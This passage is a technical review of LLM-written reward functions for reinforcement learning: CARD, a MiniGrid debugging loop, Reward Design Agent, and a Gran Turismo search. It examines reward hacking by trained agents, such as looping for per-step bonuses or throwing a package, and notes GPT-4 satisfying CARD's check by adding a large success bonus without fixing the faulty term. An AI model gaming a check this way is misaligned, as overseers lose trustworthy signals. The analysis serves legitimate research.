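Human rankings take less work than judging every policy, but they still need a person. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that needs no human rankings. GPT-4 writes a reward function, CARD trains a policy on it and records 100 runs, and the simulator reports which of them succeeded. Every successful run counts as better than every failed one. When GPT-4 revises the code, CARD applies the new function to the recorded runs and checks whether the successful runs score higher than the failed ones. If more than 80% of these comparisons are correct, CARD trains a policy on the new function. Otherwise it skips training and sends GPT-4 the result, with the details of two runs, as feedback for another revision.

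CARD did about as well as the expert-written rewards or better on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks, and Eureka used about 47 times as many tokens as CARD. Leaving out the feedback from the check could lower success substantially on the three tasks where Sun and colleagues tried it. It is hard to say how much training the check saved, because the first function always goes to training, as no runs exist yet, and the main experiments used only two rounds of revision. In the algorithm as printed, the last revision also leaves the loop unchecked. A third round made the policy considerably worse on two tasks.

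CARD's preferences come from the success test, so the check misses any failure the test misses. If the cup robot's test only requires the cup to be on the table, the original code passes every comparison despite the spill. CARD also needs both successful and failed runs, so it has nothing to compare if the first policy never succeeds.

GPT-4 can also satisfy the check without repairing the faulty part of the code. For the task "Unlock the door by rotating the lock counter-clockwise", its second version rewarded an entry of the lock's orientation, in a line that GPT-4 had labeled a placeholder in a comment. After the check failed, GPT-4 deleted the rotation term and added a bonus of 10 for having the object near its goal position with the gripper partly closed. The revision helped, and the success rate rose sharply. But a large bonus for finishing will give successful runs a higher total reward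 than failed ones almost regardless of what the other terms reward.

CARD compares the average reward per step instead of the return, because episodes often end on success and a long failure could otherwise have a higher return than a short success. Training, however, maximises the return. If a reward function gives an agent more total reward for lingering near the goal than for finishing, the agent has an incentive to linger, which averaging hides.

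*PROF* (2025) describes a method that learns from recorded data alone and takes its preferences from demonstrations. The method scores reward code by how often expert runs have higher returns than runs from a mixed dataset and runs with added noise. It requires no success test, but it assumes that the expert did what the designer wants.

### Runs that nobody ranked

The cup code with the bonus of 0.1 per step scored 0.67 on runs A to D. Under this code, a robot that stands at the counter with a full cup for 500 steps earns a reward of 50, more than three times as much as a robot that does the errand properly. The ranking included no such run, so the coefficient could not reflect this problem. An agent in training would very probably learn this behavior, since standing still is easy.

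Adding this run to the ranking only partly reveals the problem. The designer would presumably place it behind A and C but ahead of the two spills. That gives seven concordant pairs and three discordant ones, so the coefficient is still 0.4. The original code scores 0 on the same five runs. The coefficient weights every pair equally, but training pushes the policy toward whatever has the highest return, so a designer who uses the coefficient should also check which run the reward ranks first.

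The Mirage reward exposed this weakness in EPIC distances, where the result depended on which transitions the sample included. Muslimani and colleagues' advice to vary the behaviours reduces it, but someone still has to think of the behaviours or find a policy that produces them. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a method that needs no recorded runs. It builds imagined runs from features proposed by a language model and learns a reward from preferences over them. In the tests, the preferences came from the true reward function instead of people, and the learned rewards had higher coefficients than those of other methods that do not sample the environment. Imagined runs can include a robot that never moves, but if the language model omits the water from its features, no two imagined runs will differ in whether the water spilled.

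Another remedy is to rank the exploits that training finds. In their Gran Turismo system, Ma and colleagues use the coefficient to discard weak candidate rewards before training, and after each round they add preferences over the newly trained agents to the preference set. If whoever compares the runs recognises a loophole as a fault, an agent that exploited it in one round would then count against similar rewards in the next.

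## A 2026 MiniGrid study: diagnosing faulty reward code from training signals

The trajectory alignment coefficient can expose a fault only if a recorded episode shows it. Briefly training an agent on the new reward code produces new episodes, in which the agent is already looking for easy reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, built a debugging loop that uses the average reward per episode and the share of episodes that succeed, both measured from this training. They tested it mainly in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds.

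### Keys, doors and a reward function

In MiniGrid's DoorKey tasks, the agent has to "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a page of the official MiniGrid documentation, gives the built-in reward. The agent gets nothing until it reaches the goal, when it receives

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

An agent that arrives halfway through the time limit therefore gets 0.55. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key and use it to reach an object behind a locked door. Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* gives the same formula and defines success as picking up the correct object.

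These built-in rewards are about as faithful as a reward can be, because an agent cannot get past a locked door without the key. But they are sparse, so Wang and colleagues asked a language model to add helper terms to make the task easier to learn.

The model's code runs after every step. It receives the action number, the built-in reward and a dictionary called `info`, which includes the agent's position, the object it is carrying and a short text about any event, such as a door opening. The code can also check whether it has already given a bonus, using a memory that empties at the start of each run. The prompt's instructions are to start from the built-in reward, add one-time bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3 for subgoals, and keep them small compared with the reward of about 1 for reaching the goal.

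An agent then trains on the code for 500 runs, which Wang and colleagues call a probe. If at least 95% of the runs succeed, the loop stops. Otherwise the model gets back its code, the two averages, any automatic warnings and a list of common mistakes, and writes a new version. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains from scratch for 3,000 runs, and the result is its success rate over the last 100. Wang and colleagues usually repeated the whole procedure ten times for each task and method, with new reward code each time.

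### Reward flooding

In one DoorKey run on an 8×8 grid, the model wrote a function that gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The smallest circle takes four forward steps and four turns, which earns 0.08. If an episode lasts 600 steps, the agent can complete 75 laps and collect 6, while reaching the goal earns less than 1 and ends the episode.

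Potential-based shaping would rule out this loophole, because its terms cancel when the agent returns to where it started. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that Eureka and Text2Reward lack this protection, so bad model output can change the optimal policy. It recommends that designers either use potential-based terms or explain why they need something else.

Flooding can also be subtle. Wang and colleagues print a function that gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step on which the agent holds the key while the door is still closed. It also subtracts 0.02 per step in the last fifth of the time limit. The example here assumes a limit of 600 steps, no discounting, and two agents that both pick up the key at step 20.

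| | Opens door | Reaches goal | Key and door bonuses | Holding the key | Built-in reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt agent | step 30 | step 60 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.46 |
| Slow agent | step 460 | step 480 | 0.45 | 4.4 | 0.28 | 5.13 |

The code gives a much higher reward to the agent that stands idle with the key for 430 steps. Both runs count as successes, so they affect the success rate equally, but their built-in rewards differ.

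### Misread interfaces and weak bonuses

The other common fault is misreading the environment's interface. Wang and colleagues found functions that used the wrong action numbers or looked up entries that do not exist in `info`. In MiniGrid, actions 0, 1 and 2 mean turn left, turn right and move forward. A model that mistakes the numbers for compass directions might reward action 1 as a step to the right, when it only turns the agent on the spot.

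An invented entry name can be harder to notice. Suppose the code adds a bonus when `info.get("door_open", False)` is true, but `info` has no `door_open` entry. The call then returns the default, False, at every step, so the code runs without an error but never adds the bonus.

Documentation can mislead a model too. The *Key Corridor* page lists the toggle action as unused, but agents use it to open doors, including the locked door in this task. Wang and colleagues' prompt, however, lists toggle among the actions.

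The researchers also describe weak shaping, in which the bonuses are too small to guide learning. Among 49 functions that had gone through revision, they labelled 23 as flooding, 17 as interface errors and one as weak shaping. The other eight had no single clear fault. Interface errors dominated in the grid worlds and flooding in the simulated robot tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the same 49 functions, and its labels matched the researchers' on 35. It identified all 17 interface errors but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding. This suggests another model can recognise the main faults, although the reference labels came from the same researchers who invented the categories.

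### Three warnings

The automatic warnings never look at the code. They depend on the average shaped reward and the success rate in the probe.

| Warning | Average reward | Success rate | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | above 0.5 | below 0.2 | |
| Shaping too weak | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | |
| Plateau | | between 0.1 and 0.7 | more than 1,000 runs, success up by less than 0.05 |

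The reward-hacking rule is based on how little the built-in reward can contribute when most runs fail. If fewer than 20% of the runs succeed, it adds less than 0.2 to the average. An average above 0.5 then means that more than 0.3 comes from helper terms, and the agent may be collecting them instead of finishing the task.

An agent that is learning normally can look the same. Suppose an agent gets the key and opens the door in every run, but so far reaches the goal in only one run out of ten. It earns an average of about 0.54 per run, with 0.45 from the bonuses above and about 0.09 from the built-in reward. Under the rule, this would count as reward hacking, and the model might then remove bonuses that were working.

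The weak-shaping rule can also fire for several reasons. A low average and low success could mean that the bonuses are tiny, that the agent never reaches the first subgoal, or that the bonus depends on an entry like `door_open`. Raising the bonus helps only if the agent can receive it.

The plateau rule could not fire at all in the main experiments, because it requires more than 1,000 runs and a probe has 500.

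By the published thresholds, the function with the key-holding bonus triggers no warning from any of the three rules. Its probe had a success rate of 29%, above the limits for the first two warnings. The model's next version still dropped the bonus, probably because the standing list of common mistakes tells the model not to add per-step bonuses.

Two revisions later, an agent trained for the full 3,000 runs on the final function succeeded 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues credit part of the improvement to new code that tracks the agent's progress across the grid. As printed, that code records the furthest position the agent has reached but never adds anything to the reward. The remaining terms are a bonus of 0.2 for the key, a bonus of 0.3 for the door, and a penalty for staying in one place for more than 60 steps. Even when a language model or a researcher has described the changes,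 it is therefore still necessary to check which lines affect the total.

### What refinement achieved

This table gives the average success rate on six of the nine grid tasks, in percent.

| Task | Built-in reward only | One attempt | After refinement | Hand-written helper terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
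| LavaGap | 64.4 | 64.3 | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The gains on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor are large. On the smaller DoorKey grid, agents already learned from the built-in reward, and some of the model's first attempts made them worse. On FourRooms, every set of helper terms did some harm, including the hand-written one. No method exceeded 1% on two of the tasks not shown.

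Longer training does not explain the gains from refinement. Wang and colleagues gave the one-attempt functions 4,500 training runs, the same total that refinement uses, and success was 57.9% on DoorKey-8×8 and 54.8% on KeyCorridor. The extra runs helped on KeyCorridor, where success was 31.2% with 3,000 runs.

### How much the warnings contributed

The model might have improved its code simply because it had another try, so Wang and colleagues removed parts of the feedback.

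| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| Revision with the two averages only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Revision with the averages and the list of common mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Revision with the averages, the list and the warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3 | 60.1 |

Asking for an improvement with only the averages did little on DoorKey and seems to have made results worse on KeyCorridor. Adding the list of mistakes recovered most of the gain. The list is the same in every round and needs no diagnosis, but it contains the researchers' knowledge of what tends to go wrong in these tasks.

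The warnings added another 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but neither difference was statistically significant. Nearly all of the DoorKey gain came from one repetition, which reached 1% without the warnings and 100% with them, raising the average over ten repetitions by 9.9 points.

Using the probe to pick the best of three separate attempts also worked nearly as well as refinement. The differences were again not significant, and the two methods tied at 24.3% on UnlockPickup. A small population search with four model calls and the same number of training runs was also competitive.

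Only the revision prompt contains the list of mistakes, so a further comparison matched the prompts. It covered three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the effect of refinement varied with the task and the model. None of the six contrasts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Without a correction, six independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. Refinement may still have an effect, but the large gains in the main table lack firm support across models.

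### False alarms and noisy reruns

Wang and colleagues also removed one warning at a time and reran the loop three times per setting. Without the reward-hacking warning, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They suspect that the warning raised false alarms there and prompted revisions that made good code worse. They keep it anyway, partly as a modest safeguard on UnlockPickup, though in this test success on UnlockPickup was also slightly higher without it (25% against 21%).

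The false-alarm explanation is plausible, but three repetitions are far too few to confirm it. Removing the plateau warning lowered success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%, even though that warning could never have fired. The 53-point drop must therefore come from chance differences between the generated functions and training runs, and it is larger than the 29-point gain from removing the reward-hacking warning.

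The tests of different thresholds are no clearer. Raising the reward-hacking limit from 0.5 to 1.0 should reduce false alarms, but KeyCorridor fell from 53% to 48%. Only changing the plateau rule's threshold had a statistically clear effect, and that rule was inactive.

KeyCorridor's headline figure looks less certain next to the other times that Wang and colleagues ran the standard loop on it.

| Experiment | Repetitions | Success with standard settings |
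|---|---|---|
| Main result | 10 | 86.7% |
| Removing warnings | 3 | 71% |
| Removing event descriptions | 5 | 55.2% |
| Changing thresholds | up to 5 | 53.2% |
| Changing the length of the probe | 3 | 40% |

The four later experiments average about 55%, still above the 31.2% for one attempt. In the main result, one repetition reached 19% and another 50%, so the other eight must have been close to 100%. Refinement on KeyCorridor usually produces either a function that works or one that mostly fails, so an average over a few repetitions depends heavily on how many failures it includes.

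Removing the event descriptions from `info` raised the KeyCorridor result from 55.2% to 86.8%. After reading the generated code, Wang and colleagues suggest that some descriptions concerned irrelevant objects and led the model to write overly specific bonuses. If so, richer interfaces can hurt performance, but results under identical settings differed by a similar amount.

### Robots that never succeed

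The reward-hacking rule fails for a clearer reason on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no yes-or-no success test, so the environment marks every run as a failure, while the average reward is around 2,000. Success was therefore always below the rule's threshold of 0.2 and reward always above its threshold of 0.5, so the warning fired in every round. The model responded by removing helper terms that had been useful.

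Wang and colleagues replaced the success-based rules for these robots with two rules about the return. One fires if the average return in the second half of the probe is less than 90% of that in the first half, and the other fires if the two halves differ by less than 5%. This removed the false alarms but did not reliably improve scores. HalfCheetah scored 2,215 with the new rules, 2,040 with the old ones and 2,190 with a single attempt, but scores varied by several hundred points between repetitions. Hopper scored 472 with the new rules and 525 with the old ones. An agent trained on the built-in reward for 1,600 runs instead of 1,000 reached 882.

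The new rules are also much less useful for judging faithfulness. If the code rewards a robot for hopping backwards, the return can climb steadily through the whole probe without triggering either rule. The rules detect unstable or stalled learning, which a perfectly faithful reward can cause just as easily.

### Which function the model happened to write

The spread between repetitions can come from the reward function the model wrote and from the randomness of training. To separate the two on DoorKey-8×8, Wang and colleagues first trained ten agents on one function, each with a different random seed, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. They then trained ten agents with the same seed, each on a different function, and the standard deviation was 47.5 points.

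In a fuller follow-up, they trained an agent on every combination of five reward functions and five seeds. On DoorKey-8×8, the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variation in success, with a bootstrap interval of 66% to 100%. The training seed's estimated share was zero.

A standard deviation of about 47 points is close to the largest possible for success rates that average 58%, so nearly every function either works almost always or fails almost always. The 58.3% for one attempt is best read as roughly six in ten functions working, rather than a typical agent finishing 58% of its runs.

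The best-of-three result fits this reading. If each function independently has a 58.3% chance of working and the probe always picks a working one when there is one, the selected function will work with probability 1 − 0.417³, or about 93%. Wang and colleagues measured 92.3%. The same calculation for KeyCorridor gives 67%, but they measured 60.1%. They note that separate attempts at a task often share the same flaw, which would explain a shortfall, though so would noise.

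A single generated function is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model translates instructions. If 60% of a model's functions work, a single sample will still fail 40% of the time. Ten functions leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 10 points takes more than 90 functions. Reporting only the best result of a search can also hide differences between models. With 16 samples per round, as in Eureka, a model that writes a working function 60% of the time will almost certainly produce at least one, but so will a model that succeeds only 30% of the time.

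The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On KeyCorridor, the function accounted for an estimated 50% of the variation, but the interval runs from 0% to 90%. On Hopper, it accounted for 7% and the training seed for 30%. Most of the rest was unexplained, and all the intervals were wide. After a poor result on a task like DoorKey-8×8, it makes sense to suspect the code first, but on a robot task, training the same function again with another seed may be the better first step. All of these experiments used PPO, so the split could differ with another training algorithm.

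### The success test behind the diagnosis

Except on the running robots, Wang and colleagues' warnings all use the success rate, and so does the rule that ends the revisions. The method works in MiniGrid because the environment already checks whether the agent has finished the task, and finishing it satisfies nearly all of the instruction. Like CARD's check, the diagnosis misses whatever the success test leaves out. If the test ignored spills, a cup robot that spilled on every run could still have a success rate of 100%, and the loop would stop before the first revision. A designer without an adequate test needs another way to judge the behaviour, such as a model that judges videos of it or a metric that a language model writes.

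## Reward Design Agent: comparing task success with adherence to the instruction

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images together with text, can check videos of a trained agent for faults that a success test misses. Lee and colleagues built a VLM into a reward search called Reward Design Agent. They graded the resulting policies with the benchmark's success test and with a score for how well the behaviour followed the instruction. In their main example, a simulated humanoid has to push a package to a target. When trained on a reward from Eureka, it threw the package instead, and the throw passed the success test.

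### One round of the search

GPT-5 does all the language and vision work inside the search. It receives the instruction, a picture of the scene and the environment's code, including the success condition. It splits the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and up to ten for a long one. The package task has seven, from standing upright to stopping the package within 0.1 m of the target.

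GPT-5 then writes four reward functions for a tabletop task or eight for a humanoid task. Each is a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks, plus a large one-time reward for success. The system trains a policy on each function and records three runs of each policy.

For each run, GPT-5 receives 20 images, the reward code and the values of the reward terms during the run. It scores each subtask 1, 0.5 or 0 and gives a reason. The policy's score is the average over subtasks and runs, and the reward function behind the highest-scoring policy goes into the next round. Eureka instead selects the reward function by the task metric.

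GPT-5 may then reword one subtask that led to unintended behaviour. It writes new reward functions, each with one targeted change to the winner. The search runs for five rounds and takes 20 to 40 GPU hours for a tabletop task, or 240 to 360 for a humanoid task. Scores from different rounds are not strictly comparable because the subtask wording can change, but the system still returns the best reward across all rounds.

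### Two hands on the package

The task counts as a success once the package is less than 0.1 m from the target horizontally, and the episode then ends. The test doesn't depend on the package's height or the robot's hands, so by the printed code, a package in mid-air above the target would count as delivered. The package is also easier to throw than its size suggests, because the code describes a cube 80 cm wide that weighs only about 2.6 kg.

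In an early round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package and pushed. GPT-5 gave this 0.5 on the subtask of placing both hands on the rear face. It reworded the subtask to require flat palms and continuous contact with both hands, then changed the reward code to match. The new code computes a contact score for each hand and multiplies the rewards for moving the package forward and for approaching the target by the lower score. If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, the robot gets only a tenth of these rewards.

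Multiplying the reward by a term for the hands is stricter than adding one, because with a sum the robot can give up the hand reward and still collect the rest, as the leaning humanoid did.

However, the new condition scores each hand mainly by its distance d from the centre of the rear face, through the factor exp(−5d), and doesn't measure contact. Two palms flat on the package, each 20 cm from the centre, score about 0.36, while two hands held together in the air, 10 cm behind the centre, score about 0.60. The condition penalises a push with the arms hanging down, but it also favours an odd hand position over a natural one.

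The first reward function printed for this task has two other faults. One is in the term for standing tall, which compares the height of the pelvis with 1.65 m, almost certainly the height of the robot's head. The pelvis is only about 1 m high when the robot stands, so standing up adds almost nothing to the reward through this term. This is the same kind of mistake as the cup code's `water_height`.

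The other fault is that the weights reward keeping the package just short of the target more than delivering it. Success gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode. With the discount factor of 0.98, a steady reward of 0.16 per step is worth the same in the long run, since 0.16/0.02 = 8. An upright torso and a package just outside the target zone already give about 0.29 per step.

In the run Lee and colleagues show for this task, the package stopped near the target and stayed there until the episode ended without success. GPT-5's response included the missed target but not the incentive to stop short. GPT-5 did better on a tabletop task in which a robot arm held a charger in front of a socket without plugging it in. It identified that the reward levelled off near the socket, which left little incentive to push.

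These examples are hard to follow as complete repairs. The reward terms named in the analysis of the package run do not match those in the printed function, so the analysis and the function probably come from different candidates.

GPT-5's scores are also not fully independent of the reward code. GPT-5 is prompted to describe the behaviour from the images and then classify success using the reward values. If a reward term measures the wrong thing, its value can mislead the analysis. For example, a spill penalty that stayed at zero while the cup robot spilled would look like evidence that the water was still in the cup.

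### How GPT-4.1 rated the videos

The researchers used a different model, GPT-4.1, to grade the final policies. They recorded five videos of each trained policy and gave GPT-4.1 the instruction and 50 images from each video, but no reward values. GPT-4.1 rated each video four times on a scale from 1 to 5, which makes 60 ratings per task across three training seeds. Lee and colleagues call the result the alignment rate, but this section uses the term adherence score.

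On this scale, 1 is an unrelated or failed attempt, 3 has some correct actions but key errors, 4 follows most steps and achieves the goal, and 5 does everything as intended. According to the appendix, the researchers divided the average rating by 5. That would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but their charts include scores of 0.00. The formula (rating − 1)/4 fits the charts better. If that formula is correct, an adherence score of 0.30 is an average rating of 2.2, and 0.67 is 3.7.

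The score is also less precise than 60 ratings would suggest, because the ratings cover only three trained policies. The researchers do not report how often repeated ratings of the same video agreed. Allowing for rounding, every reported task score is a multiple of 1/24, whereas averaging 60 ratings would allow steps of 1/240. Using six ratings per task would produce this pattern, as would taking the median rating for each policy before averaging over seeds.

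The adherence scale measures both how the robot does the task and whether it reaches the goal. It gives no rule for choosing between a robot that spills water from its cup but reaches the goal and one that keeps the water in the cup but stops short. The designer preferred the second, but GPT-4.1 might not.

### Success and adherence side by side

The tests used 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. The Eureka baseline used GPT-5, the same instructions and the same training budget. The other baselines were the benchmarks' own dense rewards and a sparse reward for passing the success test.

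| Reward | ManiSkill adherence | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench adherence | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Expert dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sparse reward | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

According to the paper's text, the expert rewards score 0.25 for adherence and 0.08 for success on HumanoidBench, but the individual task results average 0.16 and 0.05, which match the paper's chart.

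On the tabletop tasks, Reward Design Agent and Eureka are close. Reward Design Agent leads in adherence only because of two tasks, lifting a peg upright and plugging in the charger. On the other ten, Eureka averages 0.96 in adherence and Reward Design Agent 0.94. On the humanoid tasks, Reward Design Agent is clearly ahead in adherence and somewhat behind in success. This table shows the four humanoid tasks and three tabletop tasks where the two measures or the two methods differ most clearly.

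| Task | Reward Design Agent: adherence | Reward Design Agent: success | Eureka: adherence | Eureka: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package (humanoid) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Push box on table (humanoid) | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Door (humanoid) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Basketball (humanoid) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Lift peg upright | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Plug in charger | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
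| Insert peg from the side | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The package task shows most clearly that success alone does not measure adherence to the instruction. Both methods almost always deliver the package, but Eureka throws it, with an average rating of about 2.2, while Reward Design Agent pushes it, with one of about 3.7. The project page, *RDA*, describes Reward Design Agent as the only method to solve package delivery. Eureka's success rate is 0.95, so that is true only if solving the task includes pushing the package.

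The same gap appeared during the search. Reward Design Agent reached a success rate of 1.0 on the package task within the first two rounds, when its adherence score was only 0.30 because the humanoid was leaning on the package. By the last rounds, adherence had risen to 0.68 while success stayed at 1.0. A loop that stops at high success, like the one in the MiniGrid study, would have stopped with the leaning humanoid. Eureka's selection step would not have favoured a two-handed push either, since both behaviours get the maximum score on the task metric.

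### The ablation on video analysis

Lee and colleagues started with Eureka and added the parts of their system one at a time. They averaged the results over two tasks, plugging in the charger and delivering the package.

| System | Adherence | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also starts training from the previous round's best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also analyses videos of the runs | 0.82 | 0.83 |
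| Also uses subtasks (full system) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Video analysis accounts for nearly all of the gain in adherence, and the increase from 0.35 to 0.82 is large enough to be convincing even with three seeds. But Eureka did especially badly on these tasks, so the average benefit over all 16 tasks must be smaller. The ablation also doesn't show how the analysis helps. It could improve the written feedback that guides the next reward function, or the choice of which function to keep.

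The evidence for subtasks is weaker. In the main results, the full system's success rate on the charger task was only 0.67, which would lower its average over the two tasks to about 0.83, the same as without subtasks. The two experiments may have used different numbers of candidates, since the main one used four per round for tabletop tasks. In a separate test, increasing the candidates per round from one to eight raised adherence from 0.46 to 0.84 and success from 0.20 to 1.00. A search with a single candidate did far worse than the full system, even though it had the same video analysis.

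### Full marks for a missed basket

The basketball result casts doubt on the adherence score. *HumanoidBench* (2024) defines the task as catching a ball and throwing it into the basket. Reward Design Agent's policies got a perfect adherence score of 1.00, although none of their runs passed the success test. On the rating scale, only the descriptions for 4 and above mention achieving the goal, so a run that doesn't score a basket should get 3 at most.

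The ratings seem more likely to be wrong than the success test, because Lee and colleagues write that the rewards for catching the ball kept the humanoid from learning to throw it into the basket. The 50 images taken from a 500-step video show only one step in ten, which may be too few to tell whether a ball went in. If the basketball score were 0.5, equivalent to a rating of 3, Reward Design Agent's average on the humanoid tasks would fall from 0.70 to 0.57. That would remove more than half of its lead over Eureka, which averages 0.47.

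The charger task suggests a similar weakness. The adherence score is 1.00, but a third of the runs failed the success test, which requires the charger to be within 5 mm and 0.2 radians of its final position. An error of 6 mm is easy to miss on camera. The success test, however, doesn't measure how the package travelled. Each measure therefore detects faults that the other misses, and averaging them would hide both kinds.

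### GPT-5 chooses, GPT-4.1 grades

Neither the paper nor its appendices report any human ratings of the videos, so nobody has shown that the adherence scores match human judgment. Two other studies give reason for caution. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5's verdicts matched human labels on 78 of 100 real-robot clips. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, tested 22 VLMs as judges of robot videos and found that none did well across all tasks.

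Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the grader to reduce any bias towards the work of GPT-5. This is better than Eureka's setup because the grader's scores were not used in the search. GPT-4.1 was also not shown the subtasks or reward values. But both models come from OpenAI and judge images against the same instruction, so they may make the same errors. If GPT-5 mistakes a near miss for a basket, GPT-4.1 may well do the same, and selecting policies on GPT-5's judgement will tend to produce such cases.

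The comparison with Eureka also depends on which measure each search optimised. Reward Design Agent selects for a VLM's assessment of the behaviour and scores higher than Eureka on that kind of assessment. Eureka selects for success and is slightly ahead on success in the humanoid tasks. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, since Eureka received the same instruction and its reward still allowed the throw. But the results are better evidence of what success-based selection misses than of which system is better overall.

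HumanoidBench has no written instructions for its tasks, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. The benchmark defines the package task as "Move a box to a randomly initialized target position", which a throw satisfies. Their short instruction tells the humanoid to stand behind the package, maintain contact and push. A longer version in the appendix adds that it should use both hands and push smoothly. A humanoid that leans its torso on the package follows the short version but not the long one, so its score of 0.30 is easier to justify if GPT-4.1 was given the long one.

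The wording of the instructions may also favour Reward Design Agent. The package instruction lists steps in order, which suits a system that splits instructions into subtasks. An instruction that only described a general style, such as handling the package as if it contained glass, might be harder to split. The ManiSkill results avoid this problem because the researchers used the benchmark's official descriptions, but the two search methods performed about equally there. The evidence for a large advantage in adherence therefore comes from four humanoid tasks, and Reward Design Agent leads on three of them, including basketball.

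An inexpensive test would keep a video fixed and change the instruction, as RoboReward does to create examples of failure. GPT-4.1 could rate the video of the leaning humanoid against the full instruction and then against the benchmark's plain definition. A higher score for the plain definition would show that the rating responds to the missing hand contact. If the two scores were equal, the rating would mostly reflect where the package ended up.

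### Expert rewards that fail to teach the task

The expert rewards' adherence of 0.16 on the humanoid tasks does not show that experts translate instructions badly, because the policies trained on those rewards rarely succeeded at any task. On the package task, their success rate was 0.00 and their adherence 0.04. (One figure caption attributes task success to the expert reward, but the results and the paper's introduction contradict it.) A policy that never learned to deliver the package cannot show whether the reward would score a push higher than a throw.

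Both measures depend on the training as well as the reward. The sparse reward, for example, represents the success test perfectly, yet policies trained on it had a success rate of zero on the humanoid tasks. Each humanoid policy trained for 10 million steps, and the expert rewards might have done better with more training or a different algorithm.

On nine of the 12 tabletop tasks, the expert rewards' adherence averages about 0.90. On the other three (inserting a peg from the side, rolling a ball and plugging in the charger), it is close to zero. The overall average obscures this difference. Within the same benchmark, an expert reward can be a reasonable reference for stacking cubes but a poor one for plugging in the charger.

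Beating the expert rewards on the humanoid tasks is weak evidence of faithfulness, because those rewards are very easy to beat. They are also doubtful references for distances such as EPIC, because the experts wrote them for the benchmark's plain definitions. A reward that treated a throw and a push alike could be faithful to the package task as the benchmark defines it, but generated code that closely matched that reward would fail to follow the longer instruction.

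Checking the expert reward for the package directly would not require training a new policy. The recorded runs already include a throw, a torso push and a two-handed push, and running the expert's code on all three would show which one earns the highest return. Lee and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

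## Gran Turismo: reward search without a task metric

Every task in the Reward Design Agent experiments had a success test, even if the test missed part of the instruction. Michel Ma (not the Ma who led Eureka) and colleagues chose a goal with no such test. Their agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 had to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They kept the instruction vague so that it would not hint at what a good reward contains. During the search, a VLM compares the trained agents and one person comments on the best of them. Afterwards, the researchers grade the final agents with race statistics and compare them with GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent, which trains on a reward written by experts.

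### Contact, blame and loopholes

The game can detect contact between two cars but not who caused it. In competitions, stewards watch the race and decide. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the GT Sophy engineers' several attempts to turn the stewards' judgement into reward code. When they penalised every collision, the agent braked too readily around other cars, since it was penalised for their mistakes as well as its own. With a very large penalty, it pulled over, let everyone pass and then drove alone.

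The engineers then talked to stewards and wrote rules for assigning blame, but the agents found ways to hit other cars without breaking the rules as written. About a week before an exhibition race against top players in July 2021, in-house testers warned that the agents would be thrown out for poor sportsmanship. The engineers switched to a small penalty for any contact plus larger ones for clear offences such as rear-ending. At the event, the agents received two collision infractions and a warning, and the human drivers received one infraction.

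GT Sophy's reward has eight terms and was repeatedly redesigned over several years, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). It is a stronger reference than many benchmark rewards because its designers corrected it after watching what agents did with it. It is also a compromise between penalising blame and closing loopholes, so it does not define sportsmanship.

### One round of the search

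GPT-4o writes the reward code. It receives a list of the variables that describe the cars and the track, with a type and a comment for each, but none of the game's code. Ma and colleagues argue that few complex environments have code short enough to fit in a prompt. They acknowledge that they first put work into the names and comments, which probably kept GPT-4o from misreading some variables. GPT-4o describes each reward term in words, then writes it as a Python function and sets the weights. The system runs each function on random states and actions and returns any error to GPT-4o to fix.

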